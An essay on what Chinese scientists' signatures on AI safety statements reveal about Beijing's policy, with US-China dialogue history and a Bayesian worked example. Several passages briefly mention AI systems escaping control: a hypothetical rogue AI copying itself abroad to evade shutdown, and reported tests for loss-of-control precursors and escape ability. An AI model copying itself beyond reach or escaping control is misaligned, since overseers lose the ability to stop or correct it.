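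The wish for prestige does not fully explain Chinese interest in AI safety. A small group of Chinese scientists was already worried about it in the late 2010s, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, well before there were summits at which China could gain from it. Xi has also called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and many similar official remarks. MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, selected them to show that China is willing to cooperate. The collection is therefore good evidence that officials make such remarks, but weaker evidence of how much the remarks matter in Beijing.

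Small changes in official wording are perhaps more informative, because they attract less foreign attention. A DigiChina contributor points out that Xi distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks of AI. The first term suggests a worry about flaws in the models themselves, not only about people misusing them. Guo used the same terms on 15 September. The new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before, mentions self-improving AI, one of the dangers Amodei had described.

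Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's technology policy research, thinks Beijing takes the risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. Her view explains the events of September better than the purely cynical account does. Officials who cared only about prestige could have welcomed the American warnings and blamed the Americans for the race. If the danger had been their only concern, they would have said more about Amodei's proposal to slow down.

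Even sincere Chinese officials may mean something different by "control" than Western signatories do. The DigiChina contributor sees signs that the Party is moving towards a broad definition that includes preserving human judgement and power. Western debates focus more on whether a superintelligent system could kill or overpower people. Chinese and Western signatories could therefore sign the same statement about keeping AI under human control and then disagree about which research or rules it requires.

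They may also disagree about how hard control would be. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, Kuo imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. A government confident that it can do this has less reason to accept limits beforehand. That confidence may be misplaced, because these measures would not stop a system that had already copied itself to servers abroad.

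Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's view of open models. But judging by how China handled Covid-19, she expects the government to withhold information about the incident. If she is right, the London signatories' request that countries exchange information about AI-enabled attacks would be hardest to meet when it mattered most, even if Beijing took the danger seriously.

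## How do the American and other Western governments read them?

American officials have said as little in public about IDAIS as Chinese officials have, and no administration is known to have endorsed or rejected any of its statements. Outsiders have to infer how the US government reads the statements from what it says about global AI rules and contact with China. The White House worries mainly about losing the lead in AI, while many members of Congress worry about leaks to the Chinese military. Federal agencies enforce rules that treat some of the signatories' institutions as a security risk.

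### The White House

Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 drew a Chinese protest about ideological lines. Vance also rejected safety as the main subject, saying that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. CnAISDA made its debut at the same summit, just as the US government was losing interest in AI safety institutes. In June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

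On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Two days earlier, campaigners had launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Yao and Xue had signed, at the UN in New York. Kratsios was probably not responding to the call, but he was rejecting the kind of enforceable international agreement it sought. Trump was more open to a narrow project, and the day before Kratsios spoke he had offered to lead work on an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons.

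In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A day later he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

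These remarks can be reconciled. Trump objects to international bodies and to anything that would make American companies lose their lead, but he will consider a limited arrangement that he makes himself with Xi. The IDAIS statement from Shanghai doesn't fit that position because it calls for an international coordinating body. The London statement fits better because it leaves out the UN and gives the United States and China special responsibility. However, its legal compact would delay releases by American companies, which Trump would be very unlikely to consider moderate.

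"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI. In that vocabulary, the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which Yao signed, sounds like a call to ban AI.

### Congress

Members of Congress have paid more attention to research ties than to joint statements. In September 2024 two House committees published *CCP on the Quad*, a report on American universities' work with China. They counted nearly 9,000 papers over about a decade that had Chinese co-authors and some Defense Department funding, and argued that taxpayers were helping China's military modernise. Co-authorship is a crude measure because anyone could read the published papers, but joint work can pass on skills that never appear in a paper, which is what the committees feared.

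Two bills proposed in 2025 would have gone further than the disclosure rules already in force. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science money to researchers who collaborated with people tied to hostile foreign entities. The House added a version to its annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned Americans from AI research with Chinese entities. Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States".

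Neither bill was aimed at safety dialogues, and signing a statement may not count as research. The 2024 *Science* article is a harder case, because Yao, Xue and Zhang wrote it with Western scientists. Under a strict reading of Moolenaar's bill, an American co-author might have had to choose between such a paper and a federal grant.

Some members of Congress want to hear from Chinese scientists. Senator Sanders's meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026 included Zeng Yi as well as Xue, according to MIRI. Zeng said there that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was reacting to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, VOA reports. It is safer for a member of Congress to quote an American executive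 than a Chinese State Council counsellor, even when both give much the same warning.

### The agencies that restrict contact

In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. The department listed it with other Chinese organisations that it accused of developing advanced AI and computing for users close to the military. The academy, which describes itself as a non-profit research body, said the decision had no factual basis. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the listing to the Biden administration, but Trump had taken office two months earlier.

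Under the listing, exporters need a licence, which they will rarely get, to send the academy goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. The listing does not forbid conversation, so Max Tegmark could still speak at the academy's annual conference, as he did in 2024. But an American researcher who brought unpublished software for testing models might need a licence. Because the academy belongs to CnAISDA, the same problem could arise in any technical exchange between CnAISDA and an American institute. Asia Society thinks the listing would make it awkward for the academy to take part in official talks.

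Asia Society reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department also used export-control law to bar "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards. Read literally, "foreign nationals" includes Bengio, a Canadian, as well as Yao.

CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the American government, but it can't license them or stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. Officials who saw Burns removed over his ties to an American company have little reason to form ties with that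 community.

### Mouthpieces or partners?

Sceptics of the joint statements make two arguments. The first is that Chinese scientists speak for the Party. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, argues that Beijing's AI proposals are part of a wider effort to reshape international norms in its favour. China's texts stress national sovereignty and do not mention free expression. Beijing also declined to endorse a 2024 plan for responsible military AI that dozens of countries backed, although both China and the United States refused to endorse a similar declaration in early 2026.

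Wang's evidence concerns the Chinese state's documents. It would count against the scientists if they used the same language in joint texts, but the IDAIS statements leave out Beijing's slogans. A suspicious official could answer that the statements also leave out anything that would embarrass the Party, and that this matters more.

In the second version, the scientists' beliefs are irrelevant because any slowdown they help bring about would benefit China. No senior American official is known to have said this about an IDAIS signatory, but it follows easily from the administration's view of the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier.

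This argument overlooks what the signatories asked of China. The London statement's delays would most affect open-weight models, where Chinese companies are strongest. It also seems unlikely that Beijing was using scientists to promote a slowdown, since its own newspapers attacked the American proposal for one in September 2026. The argument is stronger if only one country would keep its promises, but a scientists' statement can't establish whether that is true.

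A more practical suspicion concerns access. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety without testing it. Asia Society notes that in Washington this can easily sound like a request for sensitive American technology.

Hopeful readers take the scientists' words to show that the United States has someone to negotiate with. American campaigners for a slowdown need this to be true, because the most common objection to one is that China would never join. MIRI tried to answer that objection in a July 2026 memo. The memo is three pages long and has a footnote for nearly every quotation, which suits a congressional aide with little time.

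MIRI presents the memo as a collection of statements by the Chinese government and "prominent figures". The first seven of its twelve entries are official, quoting Xi, other leaders, diplomats and the Bletchley Declaration. The last five are about CnAISDA, Yao, Xue, Zeng and Xiao Qian, a scholar at Fu Ying's centre. MIRI gives most people's job titles, so a careful reader can tell the two groups apart. But it puts all twelve entries in one list, describes them in the title as signals "from China", and doesn't explain that the last five commit only the speaker.

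In July 2023, China's ambassador and Zeng both spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. The ambassador wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng, an invited expert, said that AI would carry a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. A reader who treats both statements as Beijing's official position will think that position was much more radical than it was.

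MIRI also calls CnAISDA "China's own AI safety institute" and dates it to June 2025, though it launched four months earlier. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, considers it a first attempt at such an institute, not really equivalent to the British or American one.

The memo is good evidence that Beijing will talk, but it does not show that Beijing would accept the international halt MIRI proposes. Several Chinese officials quoted in the memo want rules made through the United Nations, which the Trump administration has ruled out. Xiao, whom MIRI quotes on cooperation against existential risks, wrote in May 2026 that a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries was unrealistic. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she preferred narrow projects such as technical exchanges on testing, while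 a halt would require much broader cooperation.

### The official dialogue

The two governments have also been able to ask each other directly, starting with their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's foreign ministry led a delegation from six bodies, and the American side came from the National Security Council, the State Department and, as far as Sheehan recalls, the Commerce Department. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society says this was mainly because they were staffed by generalist diplomats with neither technical expertise nor authority over AI models, though a new administration hostile to its predecessor's policies might have dropped them anyway.

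In Beijing in mid-May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. China's foreign ministry announced an "intergovernmental dialogue", while Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (*Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, TAG24). He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reports that the chairs were Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already handled trade between the two countries. This gave AI a channel that both leaders cared about, but it also put economic officials in charge of the subject and meant that a dispute over tariffs or chips could disrupt the talks.

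Later that month Xi visited the White House, and each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the key passages of both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The passages otherwise match almost word for word, though the next exchange was due "by November" in one and "in November" in the other. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing kept using "AI".

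The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but it needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

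On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that both sides expected to share good practice on testing models before release and keeping human judgement in command (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that there was nothing to announce (quoted in IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

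Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

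VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Bessent's sentence also contains two different standards. A drone that autonomously chose and attacked a single vehicle would break the first but perhaps not the second. The difference matters in practice because the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. If the two governments write the agreement down, they will have to choose between the two standards.

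Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Washington evidently intends to keep restricting Chinese AI while it discusses the dangers of AI with China.

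United Daily News reported that officials had set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, again within the trade talks. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Do the signatories have a seat?

No IDAIS signatory is known to have taken part in the official talks. Before the first session, Sheehan listed the Chinese bodies likely to send delegates, all of them part of the government or the Party. He also correctly predicted that He Lifeng would be Bessent's counterpart. The table matches each body Sheehan listed with the signatories who have the closest known connection to it. The connections in the last column are inferences from the signatories' posts and past work, and none means that a signatory was a delegate.

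| Subject of talks | Chinese body Sheehan suggests | Closest signatories (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy as a whole | National Development and Reform Commission | Yao and Xue, through CnAISDA |
| Mandatory testing of models | Cyberspace Administration of China | Zeng, through his report for the World Internet Conference, which the administration hosts |
| Where the science is heading | Ministry of Science and Technology | Xue and Zeng, through the ministry's expert committee |
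| Industrial uses and standards | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The two managers from its research academy who signed in Shanghai |
| International governance | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Xue and Fu Ying, through their Tsinghua institute |

Sheehan and others were told that CnAISDA comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, which supports the guess by Singer and colleagues. But he can't tell whether CnAISDA has any power beyond that of its members. He sees the same tension throughout the system, where people good at talking to Americans often lack real power and those with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners.

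Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. It names Yao, Zhang and Zeng among the people most likely to supply the technical knowledge and trust that official talks will need, but notes that none of them has formal authority to negotiate. Asia Society planned to watch whether Beijing put Zeng on its team for those talks. The foreign ministry already depends on outside experts such as Xue's institute, because few of its own staff can assess advanced models.

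So the scientists will most likely brief the delegates beforehand or join a technical working group later. Either role would suit an adviser like Xue, though Americans would see little of it. Bengio and Russell, two of their Western co-signatories, have no known part in the American delegation either, and CAISI's specialists would have to compete for seats with officials from the Treasury, the security agencies and the White House.

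### Britain and Singapore

Britain has been more willing to invite Chinese scientists into official processes. It chaired the Security Council meeting in July 2023 at which Zeng spoke alongside Jack Clark of Anthropic. It also invited China to the Bletchley Park summit that November, over the objections of former prime minister Liz Truss and others in the governing party. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that a serious strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers".

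China joined the general discussion of risks on the first day of the British summit, but Sunak left it out of a smaller meeting on the second, where governments and companies agreed on plans for testing new models. Beijing paid attention to how it was invited. According to Sheehan, Chinese leaders thought Britain had invited them at the last minute, and they sent a vice minister of science. For the Paris summit, France invited them early and at leader level, and they sent a vice premier.

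The United States shut China out more completely in 2024, when it prepared to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Foreign contacts told the Chinese that China would need its own institute even to be considered. This gave Yao, Xue and their allies a useful argument at home for creating one, so being excluded by the United States may have helped bring about CnAISDA.

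British policy has since moved somewhat closer to the American one. In February 2025 Britain also declined to sign the Paris declaration, and it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But the institute has kept running the secretariat of Bengio's International AI Safety Report, for which China nominated Zeng to the advisory panel. Because the panel comments on evidence and does not negotiate, Britain can include a Chinese scientist without deciding whether he speaks for Beijing.

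Singapore goes further. One of its government institutes put Xue and Zhang on the committee behind the Singapore Consensus. Singapore has less to lose than the United States. None of its companies is competing to build the most advanced models, and it trades heavily with both the United States and China. The drawback of this openness is that the committee chose research priorities but did not address disputed policy questions.

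Singapore is no more neutral on supply chains than many American allies. In November 2026 it signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to reduce dependence on China for the materials and equipment needed for AI. Within days its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, met Chinese leaders and spoke of working together on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Australia signed the same declaration and then agreed with Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI safety and governance.

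## What does a Chinese signature tell an outsider?

When a Chinese scientist signs a joint statement, an outsider may take the signature as evidence that the scientist believes the text, that officials tolerate the signing, or that the text reflects official policy. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The most common mistake is to infer official policy from a signature that shows only belief or tolerance.

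### Belief, tolerance and policy

The best evidence that a scientist believes what he signed is that he defends it in his own words when he could have kept quiet. Zeng Yi did this early. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to stop work for at least six months on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When Shen (2023), of the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, asked him why, Zeng answered that companies were rushing to build large models while few people discussed how to prevent the risks, and he doubted that six months would be enough. If he had signed only to please foreigners, he would hardly have gone further than the letter when speaking to a Chinese newspaper.

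Officials show tolerance when a scientist keeps his posts and goes on signing, or when state institutions give him a platform. In the interview that People's Daily (2026) printed, Zeng said that the usual way of training AI on human feedback would probably fail with superintelligence. He wanted an international body able to enforce its decisions, and preferred slowing down a little to rushing ahead. He also recommended Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which may have helped get the interview published. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) reprinted excerpts with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own. Newspapers add such notes routinely, but this one fits Zeng's situation, since state media were willing to print his opinion without adopting it.

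Evidence of Chinese policy has to come from someone with the authority to state it or, better still, from a rule that is enforced. MIRI quotes China's ambassador Zhang Jun telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". Zhang was stating policy, whereas Yao would commit only himself if he used the same words.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". "China" in that sentence could mean the leadership, the regulators, a few companies or some professors at Tsinghua, and they don't all worry about the same things.

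### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese scientist has the chance to sign a joint text, and an outsider wants to know what China's leaders think of the text's main demand. The numbers in this example are invented. The outsider starts with a probability of 0.2 that the leaders support the demand, 0.6 that they are indifferent and 0.2 that they oppose it. Because officials can stop the scientist from signing, the chance of a signature is 0.8 if the leaders support the demand, 0.5 if they are indifferent and 0.05 if they oppose it.

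Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability after new evidence, multiplies each starting figure by the matching chance of a signature:

- support: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- indifference: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- opposition: 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

The three results add up to 0.47, the overall chance of a signature. Dividing each by 0.47 gives about 0.34 for support, 0.64 for indifference and 0.02 for opposition.

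The signature nearly rules out opposition, but the leaders are still almost twice as likely to be indifferent as supportive. This is because the scientist is 16 times as likely to sign under supportive leaders as under hostile ones, but only 1.6 times as likely as under indifferent ones. If he does not sign, the probabilities are about 0.08 for support, 0.57 for indifference and 0.36 for opposition. Opposition is then more likely than it was before his decision was known, but indifference is still the most likely.

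A Western scientist whose government has no veto is equally likely to sign whatever view the government holds, say with probability 0.5. The outsider's probabilities therefore stay at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Russell's signature is evidence of his own view but not of the White House's. A Chinese signature reveals more about the government because the scientist is less free.

That conclusion depends on officials considering the signature. Universities review foreign trips, but a professor can sign an online letter from his desk. If officials consider only one signature in five, and the scientist otherwise signs half the time whatever the leaders think, the probability that the leaders are opposed falls only from 0.2 to 0.17. If the scientist guesses what officials want and acts on it, the result would move back towards the first case, even without any review.

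A signature is also weaker evidence when it comes from a retired professor with no laboratory to lose or a foreign citizen who can leave. Readers can easily miss that a signatory is a foreign citizen. In 2024 Tsinghua AIR introduced Zhang Ya-Qin simply as a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and only its 2026 notice of the London meeting calls him a foreign member. Retirement does not remove every constraint, since Party discipline presumably still applies to Fu Ying.

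| Invented case | Chance of signing if leaders support / are indifferent / oppose | After a signature | After no signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can block it | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.64 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.57 / 0.36 |
| Western scientist, no veto | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Approval rarely sought | 0.56 / 0.5 / 0.41 | 0.23 / 0.61 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.59 / 0.23 |
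| Retired or foreign signatory | 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.28 / 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.60 / 0.28 |
| Leaders dislike the demand but mostly allow the signature | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.30 / 0.56 / 0.15 | 0.09 / 0.65 / 0.26 |

Figures after a signature or its absence are in the same order (support, indifference, opposition), and some sets do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

The last row matters most in practice. The first case assumes that leaders who oppose a demand will usually stop a scientist from signing it, but they may see no harm in his signing a text that nobody is about to adopt. Yao signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that the following September, the foreign ministry answered American calls to slow AI with its warning against "threat narratives". The ministry offered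 no support for a slowdown. By then Yao had signed more texts and kept his posts, so officials evidently did not mind his signing, though they may well have opposed the demand.

Counting names can also mislead, because the same official decision may lie behind more than one signature. In the original example, treating a second Chinese signature as independent of the first would raise support from 0.34 to 0.46. If one decision led to both, the second adds almost no information about the leaders. The fifteen people from Chinese institutions who signed in Shanghai are better evidence that the worry is common among Chinese experts than that the Politburo shares it.

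### What does "safety" cover?

Even a sincere signature with official backing can mislead if the two sides understand the main word of the signed statement differently. English has separate words for safety, which is mostly about accidents, and security, which is mostly about enemies. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, and it also appears in the official term for "political security", which means above all the security of Party rule.

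Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, argues that Western readers have therefore seen more agreement than exists. His main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in 2025 in the name of AI *anquan*. They list 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. A set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

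Some of the same companies and scientists work on both kinds of safety. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the Chinese industry's voluntary safety commitments also contributed to these standards, as did two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville concludes that the Party's goals seriously constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can mean when they promise safety.

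He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and said that the government was protecting the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model named some but also praised the government's efforts. The test was small, but the answers are what one would expect from the standards.

One can reply that agreement on narrow technical risks does not depend on the word *anquan*. Colville himself thinks scientists are right to discuss catastrophic risks. The London signatories described attacks that shut down hospitals and pathogens that cause mass casualties, and a reader can restate nearly all their demands without the word "safety". The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which Yao, Xue and Zhang helped to steer, includes "interruptibility" among its principles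 for AI agents. Researchers in any country can test whether an agent stops when told to.

Some Chinese researchers are already doing such work. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found measurable precursors to loss of control. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua sees the two countries converging on the importance of AI safety, but she cites recent public remarks by the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, which are weaker evidence than a test that foreigners can repeat.

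The reply works better for measurements than for remedies. The London signatories wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data. The Chinese standards also require filtering, partly for political reasons. Engineers from both countries could agree on how to build a filter while their governments disagree about what it should remove. The same is true of the signatories' request for user monitoring, because governments define misuse differently. Both language versions ask for safeguards for users' privacy, but neither specifies them.

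The phrase "global public good" has a similar problem. Singer and colleagues note that Xue led the drafting of a July 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that applied the phrase to AI safety. Two months later it was the theme of the IDAIS statement from Venice, whose signatories reasoned that global risks need global governance. An article from Tsinghua CISS, Fu Ying's centre, presents the phrase as China's position and stresses that a few nations should not monopolise risk governance. It also points out that American talk of "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley's companies essential partners in controlling the danger. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to China's preferred vocabulary.

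### Four checks, and one signature by Yao

A reader who wants to know what a particular signature shows can ask four questions:

- Has the scientist made the same claim in Chinese, to a Chinese audience? If so, he probably wasn't just telling foreigners what they wanted to hear.
- Did he bear a cost for it? Someone who accepts a loss for a claim probably believes it, whereas the absence of any penalty is a sign of official tolerance.
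- Did officials use the wording later? This is evidence of influence only if they were not already using it.
- Does a commitment now bind a Chinese developer? This is the best evidence of policy, though the scientist may not have caused it.

The London statement is a good test because Yao signed a specific demand for a legal compact with thresholds at which a model's release must be delayed.

Chinese readers could see this demand in the translation that Tsinghua University published, but that is different from Yao arguing for it himself. His own remarks in Shanghai are more about the danger than the remedy, and their tone varies. In July 2024 he warned that people could be eliminated. *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (Sun, 2024) reports that at the same conference he discussed data security and suggested that AI could raise world output from $100 trillion to $1,000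 trillion. A year later he told Yicai Global's parent outlet that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, lacks theoretical guarantees of safety, and he attributed the worry that people might lose control to "several experts". None of these reports mentions a legal compact or delayed releases, so they are better evidence that he believes in the danger than that he believes in this demand.

Signing the London declaration has not visibly harmed Yao. His institute at Tsinghua University publicised the declaration. His undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, supplies talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups, so a rule that delayed releases might hurt his former students. This would harm him only indirectly, if at all, and it adds little to the evidence that he meant what he signed.

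Officials have since used language close to the statement's closing warning about loss of control, but this is poor evidence of Yao's influence, because Ambassador Zhang had already warned of "risks beyond human control" in July 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting. Thorbecke quotes China's account of the Shenzhen summit in November, which said that AI should be "always under human control". Chan reports that a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration warned of "extreme loss of control", citing incidents in the United States. No official Chinese text is known to echo the compact or the thresholds, the distinctive parts of the London demand.

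Some companies have begun to do a little of what the signatories asked. Thorbecke writes that Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of its GLM 5.3 model in stages, and that Moonshot reduced the cyberattack abilities of its latest Kimi model. DeepSeek paid an outside evaluator to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. These steps are recent. An analysis of 857 model releases, presumably Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026 found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent.

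The industry's safety commitments are also voluntary. When the industry updated them in July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology promised to work with the signatory companies on disclosure and testing, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2025).

Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. If the law requires developers to withhold models that cross a cyberattack threshold, the demand Yao signed in London will have become policy, whether or not he influenced the drafters. If it deals mainly with political content, his signature will still be evidence only of what he probably believes and what officials were willing to let him sign.
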